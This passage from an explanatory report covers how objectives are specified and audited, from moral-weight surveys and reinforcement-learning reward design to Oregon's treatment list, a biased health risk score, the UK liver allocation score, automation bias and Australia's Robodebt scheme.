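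Haste doesn't seem to explain why people changed their answers. On one controversial pair, they took an average of 13.7 seconds over their unusual answers and 9.1 over their usual ones. They changed their answers most when their own weights, estimated from all their choices, gave the two patients similar scores. Some may have considered the two patients equally deserving, in which case they could pick either without contradicting themselves.

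Unfortunately, close calls are also the most informative questions. If the chair prefers saving 40 lives to saving 4,000 homes, an analyst learns that she values a life more than 100 homes, whereas a choice of 40 lives over 40 homes would reveal almost nothing. A computer can shorten a survey by using earlier answers to choose the next question, but according to *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024), the benefit depends on the modelling assumptions and on how much people's answers vary.

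Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80 per cent of all possible pairs. Even models of a perfectly consistent artificial chooser agreed on only 89 per cent, so much of the disagreement came from fitting each model to only 60 or so choices. The repeated questions are therefore better evidence of instability. The participants were mostly American and had no stake in the outcome, so the choices of doctors or patients might be either more or less stable.

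### Writing a reward for a learning program

A designer can also write an objective directly. In reinforcement learning, someone writes a reward function, and a program learns by trying out actions to collect as much total reward as it can. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, to write a reward function for a small game.

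In the game, a simulated creature moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The goal is for it to be hungry for as few of its 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty at random. Participants had to assign a reward to each of four conditions. The simplest correct answer gives 1 for every step without hunger and 0 for every other step.

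| Condition | Simplest correct reward | One participant's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

Each number in the last column looks sensible on its own, but the program adds the rewards up. A creature that stays at the water and keeps drinking can earn nearly 60 points in 200 steps without eating. A trip to the food risks a long walk back at −1 a step, so the best strategy under this function is to keep drinking for ever.

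Sixteen of the 30 participants wrote a function whose best strategy failed in at least some layouts of the grid. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83 per cent of the functions worked, but only 47 per cent did when food and water were in opposite corners. Most participants judged how good each condition was by itself, and only about 30 per cent mentioned that rewards accumulate.

Trial and error did not reliably expose the mistakes. The game put the food and water in new places each time a participant trained a new creature, so someone who happened to see easy layouts could mistake a faulty function for a sound one. Participants tried four functions on average. Of the 22 who tried several and submitted one that worked in easy layouts, 15 had tried but not submitted another that did much better with at least one of three standard learning algorithms. One of them tried a function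 that scored 138,092 with one of these algorithms but submitted one that scored 1,031.

Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, but it may have been a reasonable strategy, because they had told participants that each function would be judged using the algorithm its author chose. The 53 per cent is stronger evidence of error, since a function that makes drinking for ever the best strategy is wrong with any algorithm that optimises it well.

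Trial and error is common outside the laboratory too. In a separate survey of 24 practitioners by Booth and colleagues, 92 per cent had used it to design their latest reward function. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that designers also used trial and error in all eight publications on self-driving cars that described how the rewards were designed.

One proposed remedy is for the program to take the written function less literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that treats the function as evidence of what its designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind, and acts cautiously in new ones. Another remedy is to check the function against people's preferences. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a measure of how closely a function's ranking of behaviours matches a person's,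 and warns that the result may mislead if the person's stated preferences are inaccurate. The changing answers about kidney patients suggest this is a real danger.

### Lives against cash

GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, uses what it calls moral weights to compare programmes that save lives with programmes that give money to poor families. It counts doubling one person's consumption for a year as 1 and saving the life of a five-year-old as 134. Its staff originally supplied these weights.

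GiveWell funded a survey by the research organisation IDinsight to learn what the people affected would choose. IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences* reports that the team tested more than ten ways of asking in rural Kenya, then questioned over 1,800 people on low incomes in Ghana and Kenya. IDinsight's *Using people's preferences and values to inform funding decisions* gives the example of asking how much a household would pay for a vaccine that cut a child's risk of dying from 10 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. A family willing to pay $9 would implicitly value a life at $1,000, since 9/0.009 = 1,000. If scope insensitivity led the family to offer $9 for half the reduction as well, the implied value would double.

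GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) reports that respondents put a higher value on saving lives than the one GiveWell had been using. IDinsight's *Save a life or give cash* reports that the value was also higher than researchers had predicted from data on rich countries. In another set of questions, people chose between a programme that would save a life and one that would give cash to many families. A substantial share always chose to save the life, however many families would get the cash.

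GiveWell funded new pilots in 2025, though it doubted whether surveys were the best method. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* describes attempts to get more considered answers in Kenya and India. Interviewers checked that people had understood the task, gave them time to think and warned them about the difference between hypothetical and real choices. None of this made the preferences more consistent than in 2019. In Kenya, about a quarter of respondents still said that no number of extra cash recipients would persuade them to give up saving one more child. When the alternative to cash was access to family planning for a young woman, nearly everyone refused any amount.

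Refusals make it hard to calculate a weight. Suppose three people say that saving a child is worth as much as giving cash to 50, 100 and 300 families respectively, and a fourth says that no number is enough. If the analyst counts the refusal as an infinite answer, the four answers have no finite average, and their median is 200, halfway between 100 and 300. If the analyst drops the refusal instead, the median is 100, which halves the estimated value of saving the child.

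The right rule depends on why people refuse. Some may refuse on principle, in which case a weighted sum misrepresents their values, while others may simply reject the question. IDinsight considers both explanations possible, and its results don't distinguish between them.

A statistical model can include a separate term for such reluctance. In *Do we say what we do?*, Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2026) had 651 people choose between organ transplant policies. Their model adds a fixed penalty to any option that saves money at the expense of patients' lives or quality of life, in addition to the ordinary value of what is lost. A warning about hypothetical answers lowered the amount people would pay to save lives but not the amount they would pay for quality of life. The lower figure isn't necessarily more accurate, because the study had no real payments to compare it with. The penalty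 is also finite, so the model doesn't describe someone who would refuse such a trade however much money it saved.

It is unclear how much the 2019 survey changed GiveWell's decisions. IDinsight reports that GiveWell afterwards raised the value it placed on saving lives, but GiveWell described the balance between deaths and consumption in its 2020 weights as essentially unchanged. GiveWell had warned in *New research on moral weights* against relying too heavily on the results. It also had to decide how much weight to give the respondents' views relative to those of its staff and donors, which a survey of respondents can't settle.

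### An AI mediator

After its 2025 pilots, IDinsight called for methods that let people deliberate together. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of one such method, which needs no numerical weights. Members of a small group each write their opinion on a political question. An LLM drafts statements that it predicts the group will support, the members criticise the leading draft, and the LLM revises it. Across experiments with 5,734 participants, people preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators about 56 per cent of the time, and group members' views often moved closer together.

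Critics have objected that the members write to a machine instead of to one another, so nobody has to respond to anyone else's reasons. The measure of success also has a weakness, because people can endorse a statement that decides nothing. Supporters of each flood plan could sign a declaration that the authority should protect people and nature, but the authority would still have to choose a plan. The method may help a group agree on which outcomes belong in an objective, but a system that ranks plans would still need weights for those outcomes.

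### Whether the methods discover values or create them

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt report that most decision analysts regard weighting as a constructive process "rather than one of discovery". The experiments support a mixed view. People who choose the same kidney patient 99 per cent of the time over two weeks surely had some preference already. But someone who has never compared a wetland with a row of houses may have no number in mind, and the list of goals, the ranges and the wording will then help produce one.

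The chair may say "200 homes" a second time only because she remembers her first answer, so consistent answers don't prove that she held that value before she was asked. Measuring the same trade-off by several methods is a better test. If swing weighting gives 200 homes per life, pairwise choices give 180 and a direct question gives 220, the authority can be fairly confident that she favours plan A when only lives and homes are at stake, because all three figures are well above the 100 homes per life at which the plans tie. If the methods give 200, 40 and 900, her recommendation depends on which one the analyst used.

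A value that someone forms during an interview isn't necessarily worse than one she already held. The chair may think seriously about wetlands for the first time and reach a view she will defend for years. But in that case the analyst who chose the goals and ranges has helped to write the objective. The authority should therefore record the questions along with the weights, so that her successors can see where the weights came from and ask the questions again in a different form.

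## Audits of objectives in deployed systems

The choices between kidney patients in those surveys did not affect anyone's treatment. Health agencies have applied similar numbers to real patients, and in a few cases outsiders could check the results. An audit of an objective compares the people or treatments a system ranks highest with the purpose its owners stated. This differs from a test of accuracy, because a formula can very accurately predict the quantity it was designed for and still direct help to the wrong patients.

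### Oregon's list of treatments

In the late 1980s, Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, did not cover many poor residents of Oregon. State politicians proposed to insure more people and pay for fewer treatments. *The Oregon Plan*, written before the legislature enacted the scheme, describes an attempt to ration care openly, using community values and evidence on which treatments work. A Health Services Commission had to rank pairs of conditions and treatments, and the legislature would fund the list from the top until the money ran out.

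For its draft of 1990, the commission ranked each pair by its cost per unit of benefit, with the lowest figure first:

cost per unit = cost of treatment / (net benefit × years the benefit lasts)

Net benefit is the expected improvement in a patient's quality of life, on a scale from 0 for death to 1 for full health. The commission took its ratings of symptoms and disabilities from a telephone survey of about 1,000 Oregonians. In 1991, the physician David Hadorn published the figures behind four of the rankings. The last column shows the result recalculated from his rounded inputs.

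| Treatment | Cost | Net benefit | Years | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dental cap for an exposed tooth | $38 | 0.08 | 4 | $119 |
| Surgery for ectopic pregnancy | $4,015 | 0.71 | 48 | $118 |
| Splint for a painful jaw joint | $99 | 0.16 | 5 | $124 |
| Surgery for appendicitis | $5,744 | 0.97 | 48 | $123 |

A list that ranked treatments solely by cost-effectiveness put surgery for ectopic pregnancy next to dental caps, and surgery for appendicitis next to jaw splints. An ectopic pregnancy, in which the embryo grows outside the womb, can kill the woman. The commissioners found such results counterintuitive and stopped basing the list on cost-effectiveness alone.

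One defence of the formula is that the money for one ectopic pregnancy operation would pay for about 105 dental caps. Each cap provides 0.32 units of benefit (0.08 × 4), so 105 provide about 34, the same as the operation. Comparing one cap with one operation leaves out the other 104 patients, which resembles the scope insensitivity of the bird survey. Two neighbouring items also don't have to be equally important, since their order affects patients only if the money runs out between them.

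Hadorn thought the formula had failed for a different reason. Cost-effectiveness takes no account of the rule of rescue, the duty people feel to save an identifiable person from death when they can. On this view, a commissioner could accept that 105 caps provide 34 units of benefit and still refuse to let a woman die to pay for them. The commissioner would be rejecting the assumption, built into every weighted sum, that enough small benefits can make up for a death.

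Other critics blamed the data. If the true benefit of a dental cap were 0.04 instead of 0.08, its cost per unit would double to $238, dropping it far down the list. The same 0.04 error for ectopic pregnancy would raise the cost per unit only from $118 to $125. The ranks of cheap, minor treatments were therefore the least reliable, and such errors could occur in any of the draft list's more than 1,600 pairs. The commissioners' reaction alone isn't enough to tell whether the data or the objective was at fault. Correcting the data and asking them again would be a better test.

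For the revised list, the commission sorted treatments into 17 categories and ranked the categories by 13 criteria, including life expectancy, quality of life, cost and the number of people who would benefit. Treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery came first, maternity care second, and treatments that prevent death without full recovery third. Treatments with little or no effect on quality of life came last. Within each category, the commissioners ranked treatments using outcome data, then considered whether each position seemed reasonable. Dixon and Welch (1991), in *Priority setting*, counted 714 pairs on the finished list.

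Putting life-saving treatments in a higher category protects them from competition with large numbers of dental caps. But the more often commissioners move items by hand, the harder it is to tell from the published criteria why a treatment ranks where it does. In 1992, the federal government refused to approve Oregon's plan, saying that the survey's quality-of-life ratings could discriminate against disabled people. The state dropped those ratings, and the plan took effect in 1994.

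The state never used the 1990 draft, so nobody lost treatment because of it. Under the earlier system, Oregon had saved money by leaving people uninsured, and no list showed which treatments they went without. Supporters argued that an explicit list at least made politicians accountable for the choice. The argument over individual rankings can't show whether patients' health was better under the list than under the old exclusions.

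### A risk score that predicted cost

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as additional nurses and appointments. To find these patients, they buy commercial software that scores every patient. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited one widely used product with the records of nearly 50,000 Black and white patients at a large teaching hospital. Patients in the top 3 per cent of scores were automatically considered for the programme, and doctors could then decide whether to enrol them.

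The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year. Care for sick people usually costs more, so cost is a plausible proxy for illness. But spending also depends on whether a person can reach a doctor, afford time off work and get a referral. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses.

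Suppose two patients each have five chronic illnesses. One sees several specialists and will cost $9,000 next year, while the other struggles to get appointments and will cost $7,200. If the programme gives extra help to everyone with a predicted cost above $8,000, the second patient will miss out even if the forecasts are perfect, because he already gets less care.

The audit found this pattern in the real scores. At the threshold for automatic consideration, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more signs of uncontrolled illness, such as high blood pressure. Yet the score predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so an auditor who checked it only against later costs would have found no fault.

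*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* estimates that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The figure comes from a simulation that replaced the healthiest white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. It measures the gap and doesn't predict what a new formula would achieve.

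The researchers trained models on the same hospital's data to predict different quantities. In the highest-risk group, 14 per cent of patients were Black when the model predicted total cost, and 27 per cent were when it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. The researchers changed only the quantity being predicted, so the increase did not require data on race or a more sophisticated statistical method.

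The researchers also contacted the manufacturer, which confirmed the problem in its own national data. Together they built a new score that combined predicted illness with predicted cost. Black patients had more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score, and the new score reduced this excess by 84 per cent. The test used past records, so it shows who would have received a higher score but not whether those people would have become healthier.

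The researchers' standard is debatable too. A chronic illness appears in the records only after a doctor has diagnosed it, so patients with poor access to care may be sicker than their records show. The audit would then understate the gap. The sickest patients are also not always the ones a nurse can help most. A hospital that wanted the programme to reduce its spending would have some reason to predict cost. The audit shows a failure relative to the stated aim of helping people with complex health needs.

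Doctors' decisions allow a partial comparison with human judgement. Doctors chose whom to enrol, so they could have corrected the bias in the scores, but they corrected only a small part of it. A model trained to predict illness would have corrected much more. However, the doctors worked from a list that the score had helped to produce, so we can't tell from their choices whom they would have enrolled without software.

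### How the UK ranks patients for livers

Britain has seven liver transplant centres and fewer donated livers than patients who need them. Before 2018, each liver went to a centre based on the donor's location, and the centre chose a recipient mainly by estimated need (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*). A patient's chances therefore depended partly on who else was waiting at the same centre.

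The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes the three goals that the health service considered for a national scheme to rank patients for liver transplants. Ranking by need would give priority to the patients most likely to die on the waiting list. Ranking by utility would favour those likely to live longest after a transplant. Ranking by benefit would combine the two by favouring those whose lives a transplant would extend the most.

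Allen and her colleagues, who helped to develop the scheme, built one statistical model of survival on the waiting list and another of survival after a transplant. They simulated allocation by need, utility and benefit on patients whom the models had not seen, and compared the deaths on the list and the years of life that each rule produced. The benefit rule did best. In March 2018, it became the Transplant Benefit Score:

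score = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant

The score counts survival only during the next five years. It uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, so every new liver produces a new ranking of patients. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, says on its *National Liver Offering Scheme* page that it expected the change to increase the years of life gained from transplants and reduce deaths on the waiting list.

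The scheme covers livers from donors who have died after losing brain function. Doctors at individual centres still decide who gets livers from donors whose hearts have stopped. Patients with rarer conditions that harm them without greatly raising their risk of death have a separate queue, which gets about a tenth of the scheme's non-urgent livers, selected at random. Time on the list counts in that queue but not in the benefit score.

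### The five-year cap

The scheme's designers chose a five-year cap because they had little data on longer survival. To see how the cap works, suppose that a 30-year-old patient would live on average 6 more years without a transplant and 30 with one, and that a 60-year-old would live on average 3 more years without a transplant and 14 with one. If each patient's yearly risk of death stays constant, the expected years are as follows.

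| | Aged 30 | Aged 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Years within the next five, with a transplant | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Years within the next five, without | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Benefit within five years | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Benefit over a lifetime | 24 | 11 |

The older patient gets the higher score, even though the younger patient would gain more than twice as many years of life from a transplant. The score counts at most five years of survival after a transplant, so both patients get almost the same credit for a successful operation. Their scores differ mainly because of how soon each would die without one. Although the score nominally combines need with utility, the cap removes most of the differences in utility.

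The example exaggerates the usual advantage of youth. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compared patients with and without transplants over a longer follow-up. Patients who had a transplant between the ages of 30 and 49 lived an average of 6.4 years longer than those without one, and the difference was 6.3 years for ages 50 to 69. It was only 4.9 years for ages 18 to 29, partly because young patients without a transplant survived longer. These averages leave out survival after follow-up ended, which matters most for the young, but they suggest that a longer cap would not automatically put young adults first.

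### Who noticed the problem

*Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) criticised the scheme's treatment of patients with hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common liver cancer. It argued for transparent algorithms that patients and doctors can understand. Defenders of the score replied in *The Lancet* that young patients with cancer often have more stable livers and do less well after an early transplant, because the cancer can return. They also pointed out that mortality had fallen.

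Age became the main issue after patients could calculate their own scores. The essay *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* describes how a patient, Meredith, discovered the effect of age through a public calculator by a surgeon and data scientist who had studied the score. Without seeing the code, anyone can enter test results, change the age and see how the score changes. The essay also quotes Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, who told the *Financial Times* that people under 45 could not score high enough for priority, however ill they were.

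Trivedi's statement is one experienced doctor's view, but a 2024 modelling study by Attia, Webb and colleagues supported part of it. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response by seven patient organisations, quotes the study's main finding. The score predicted more benefit for some older patients who were too well to meet the minimum criteria for the list than for many younger patients with very severe disease. The cap alone can't easily justify this, since a person who doesn't yet need a transplant should have little to gain from one within five years.

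However, Attia, Webb and colleagues also wrote that death rates had become equal across ages and that short-term deaths on the waiting list had fallen. Older patients had presumably been at a disadvantage before 2018. Someone who thinks each patient should have the same chance of surviving the wait may welcome the shift towards older patients, while someone who wants to save the most years of life may not.

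Younger patients objected, and so did patients with primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC), a disease of the bile ducts that can make life miserable for years before it becomes immediately life-threatening. One patient in the joint response described waiting more than three years and becoming too ill to work. Another had planned suicide. The score gives quality of life a weight of zero, so their suffering could affect their rank only if it was associated with a higher risk of death.

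### Results since 2018 and the review

Allen and colleagues found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years and that patients survived longer after joining the list. Survival after transplants did not get worse.

The longer record is less clear. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, published in October 2025, 10 to 11 per cent of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list before the scheme. Since the scheme began, that share has ranged from 6 to 12 per cent, depending on the year. The share within two years of joining was 12 to 14 per cent before the scheme and 9 to 14 per cent after. Survival one year after a transplant did not change significantly.

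These comparisons are between different periods, and much else changed in between. The agency suspended offers to named patients from March to July 2020 because of the pandemic, and several centres closed temporarily the following winter. Neither the best nor the worst years since 2018 therefore prove whether the score worked. Doctors also still allocate some livers themselves. They did so for about a quarter of transplants during the ninety months, and PSC Support's *NLOS* calls this a "lifeline" for some PSC patients, because doctors could use it to help those whom the score ranked low.

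NHS Blood and Transplant monitored the scheme and made several corrections. In September 2019, an untested software change altered which patients appeared in the matching results, and staff removed it after eight days. In October 2022, statisticians updated the numbers used to calculate the score. In May 2023, the agency set the weight for being a hospital inpatient to zero after discussions with its monitoring committee, although the factor had been statistically significant. It also changed how the scheme handled patients with liver cancer, though in 2025 the charities were still asking whether this had worked.

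The agency then commissioned a formal review. PSC Support's response to a draft from September 2025 describes its main recommendations. They include:

1. a simpler score based on need, with measures of quality of life and a way to add priority for particular diagnoses
2. no use of age as an unadjusted variable
3. an appeals process and a tool with which patients and others can calculate scores

These proposals would change the objective as well as the forecasts. Ranking by need removes the question of how many years after a transplant to count, but it would not automatically help the young. In the example above, the 60-year-old also has the greater need, with 2.4 expected years to the younger patient's 3.4, so a score based only on need would produce the same ranking. The new score would therefore address the younger patients' complaint only if it also followed the recommendation about age.

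In November 2025, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025) reported that statisticians were examining the effects of the recommendations. In the December 2025 and January 2026 *Medical Director Bulletin*, Manas (2025) announced that the review was complete and that implementation would follow. Ian Rowe, one of the review's two leaders, co-authored the 2023 critique. So at the start of 2026, the agency had accepted the need for a redesign but had not finished it. PSC Support reports that earlier agreed adjustments had waited more than five years, so it has reason to press for a timetable.

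### Data, standards and selection

An auditor first needs to see what the system does to individual people. Obermeyer and colleagues could link each patient's score to their illnesses and bills. Without that link, they might have known that fewer Black patients qualified for help, but not that those who missed out were sicker. With only a public calculator, an auditor can find that adding thirty years to a patient's age raises the liver score, but needs the transplant registry to find out how many real patients this affects.

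The audit also needs a measure of the goal that is independent of the system's own target. For the risk score, this was illness instead of cost, and for the liver scheme it could be survival beyond five years. Oregon's commissioners had only their sense of what was reasonable. Checking results against that sense takes little effort and can catch a gross mistake before anyone gets hurt, but it can also lead officials to reject a correct result because it is unfamiliar.

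Even a good independent measure can't determine what a system should achieve. An audit could establish that the liver score gives up years of life in exchange for more equal death rates across ages, but not whether that trade-off is acceptable.

These three cases don't show how common bad objectives are, because outsiders tend to investigate where someone has complained, where an inquiry has opened the files, as with Australia's Robodebt scheme, or where good records exist. Suppose 50 of 1,000 systems have a seriously wrong objective, and complaints lead researchers to audit 40 of those and 60 of the others. Then 40% of the audits would find a seriously wrong objective, although only 5% of the systems have one. Audits can also understate the problem, because companies can keep their worst systems closed to researchers.

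Published complaints are also a poor way to compare the benefit score with human decisions. Anyone with a calculator can check how a different birth date would change a patient's score, but nobody can rerun a surgeon's choice from 2010 that way. A count of complaints would therefore make the score look worse than the surgeon even if both had treated younger patients the same way.

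## Field studies and inquiries on detecting errors

Outside auditors examine only a few systems, so in most agencies a mistake becomes known only if the system's users, the people it affects or the officials in charge notice it and speak up. Experiments and workplace records give some idea of how well users do this, and public inquiries have reconstructed what officials knew and when.

### Automation bias in a flight simulator

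Automation bias means accepting a system's output despite contrary evidence. It leads to omission errors, when someone overlooks a problem because the system gave no warning, and commission errors, when someone follows a wrong instruction. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes a test of both with 80 students, who kept a simulated aircraft on course while watching a map and four gauges. Half also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid sometimes failed and that the map and gauges were always right.

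Each student faced 100 events. The aid gave no prompt for six of them and a wrong instruction for another six. The table shows the average number of correct responses. The 6.0 in the third row follows from the totals.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
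| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Only one student ignored all six, and 23 per cent followed every one. They made these errors despite a general distrust of the aid, guessing that it announced about 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent.

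The aid still helped overall, adding about 11 correct responses where it was right and losing about six where it was wrong. Assuming students kept behaving the same way, it would do more harm than good only if it failed on more than about a fifth of events. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) state in the abstract of *Does automation bias decision-making?* that people without an aid outperformed people with one, in what appears to be the same experiment. That is true of the events on which the aid failed, but not of all events combined.

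In a study of two-person crews, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that crews made omission and commission errors as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, perhaps because a wrong instruction gives people something to check. These were brief simulations, and the students in the first experiment had only course credit at stake, so professionals might be more careful.

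### A fault in a child-welfare score

Workers at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that uses official records to score each report from 1 to 20. The score predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home and whether someone will report the family again. If the predicted risk of removal is high enough, the tool labels an investigation "mandatory", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline it.

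The county later discovered that database queries had wrongly returned zeros for some of the facts used to calculate the score. Workers had therefore seen scores that were too low or too high, although most were close to correct. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the correct scores and compared reports that had looked equally risky on the screen. Workers who relied only on the displayed score would have investigated these reports at the same rate, whether it was right or wrong.

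| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Labelled mandatory | 66 per cent |
| Labelled mandatory by mistake | 57 per cent |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct score higher | almost 60 per cent |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, all others | about 30 per cent |

The workers used the tool. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58 per cent of the reports that it would correctly have labelled mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71 per cent. But they also often went against it when it was wrong. When a family's removal score should have been more than 12 points higher than the one displayed, workers investigated about as often as when the label was correct.

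The fault showed trained workers false scores while they made real decisions about children who might be in danger. Researchers could not ethically have done this deliberately. The visits that followed also provide evidence beyond the score. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers offered services to more than half of those whose scores were too low and to 15 per cent of the others. Nobody visited the families whom call workers had screened out, so the visits can't show how many children the call workers missed.

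However, the fault mainly affected families with a recorded history, because a false zero changes a family's score only if the true figure is not zero. Workers could still see that history in the original database, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Workers who were hired later, or who see only the score, might do worse.

Workers could also correct for the fault without noticing it. A worker who read a long record of earlier reports and ordered an investigation may have thought only that the family needed a visit. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed the facts behind each score, though they might then have stopped reading the original records. Overriding a wrong score protects one child, but the county can't repair the database until somebody reports the pattern.

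The results are weaker for scores that were too high. Workers clearly discounted these scores only at the top of the scale, where they still investigated 57 per cent of the reports with a mistaken label. This could be automation bias, but it could also be sound judgement, since a family just below the threshold may well need a visit.

### Judges who override a bail algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied judges who receive an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release a defendant before trial and can override it. The study covers one American city, with records starting in October 2016, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. When they overrode the recommendation, 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and most judges'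 overrides were no better than random.

The other 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that these judges were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked and less likely to overreact to very noticeable events. Relevant information might include the presence of a defendant's family in court. An overreaction would be jailing everybody for a month because a released defendant has just committed a notorious crime.

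The call workers and judges may differ less in skill than these results suggest, because the call workers were correcting a broken tool. Suppose each decision has only two options, and an official overrides half of a tool's wrong recommendations and a tenth of its right ones.

| Tool's mistakes in 100 cases | Good overrides | Bad overrides | Right answers without overrides | Right answers with overrides |
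|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 6 | 60 | 74 |
| 10 | 5 | 9 | 90 | 86 |

When the same official overrides both tools, the bad tool's results improve and the good tool's get worse. An agency therefore can't take a low success rate for overrides as proof that its staff would miss a serious fault, and ordinary staff can look perceptive because their tool is faulty.

As in the New York bail study, a judge can also look mistaken for considering something that the researchers didn't score.

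### How Robodebt averaged incomes

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, people at every level noticed the error, but the scheme continued for years. The Department of Human Services began it in 2015 to recover welfare payments from people it suspected of under-reporting their earnings. Australian benefits depend on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office supplied annual totals. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the department handled this mismatch.

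Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and receives benefits for the other 13 fortnights. She truthfully reports no earnings while on benefits. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume each dollar of earnings reduces her benefit by 50 cents.

1. The tax office reports her pay for the year, $26,000.
2. The department's computer divides this by 26 and assigns her $1,000 for every fortnight.
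3. It compares the $1,000 with the zero she reported and infers that she hid $1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights.
4. The department invites her to prove otherwise, possibly with payslips from several years earlier.
5. If she doesn't, it demands $500 for each of the 13 fortnights, or $6,500 in total.

Robodebt's income averaging works for someone with steady pay. The department had previously used averaging only occasionally, usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that it would be reliable. But almost no benefit recipients with earnings had completely stable ones, according to an analysis by Professor Whiteford, a critic of the scheme since 2017, described in the ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*. Students were especially exposed to errors because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide, according to The Conversation's *Why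 robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*.

### The warnings and what happened to them

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) lets readers trace the main warnings.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the law | Human Services went on developing the scheme |
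| January 2015 | Social Services officials objected directly to Human Services | Human Services removed words such as "averaging" from its draft brief |
| 2016 to January 2017 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her managers and then the head of the department that the process could not establish debts properly | The head of the department failed to engage with her concerns |
| Early 2017 | Recipients, journalists and welfare groups complained publicly | The minister adjusted the process and used the media to attack critics |
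| March 2017 | A tribunal ruled that averages were insufficient evidence of a debt | The department did not appeal, but kept averaging |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm gave Social Services draft advice on whether averaging was lawful | Officials never had the advice finalised |
| 2019 | Two recipients went to court, and the Solicitor-General advised that the method was unlawful | In November, the government stopped raising debts solely from averages |

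In 2014 the Department of Human Services compared averaged debts with debts that staff had worked out by hand, and just over 95 per cent of the amounts differed. That figure doesn't measure how large the differences were, but it was a warning that should have prompted the department to find out.

The scheme survived partly because the government had budgeted for savings of $4.77 billion, and abandoning averaging would have left a budget shortfall. The Attorney-General's Department describes officials under intense pressure who were afraid to deliver bad news. After a pilot in 2015, for example, staff drafted a brief on the results for the head of the department, but a manager stopped it. The scheme saved about $406 million and cost $971 million.

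Officials also deceived the people whose job was to check them. The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 did not mention averaging and promised no change in how the department assessed income. When the Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about government, began investigating in January 2017, Social Services first withheld its 2014 legal advice, then handed it over with a false explanation. The Ombudsman concluded in April that the scheme complied with the law, and both departments kept citing his report to defend it.

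In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by intentionally misleading Social Services in 2015 and the other by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission found no corrupt conduct by the other four people the Royal Commission had referred to it.

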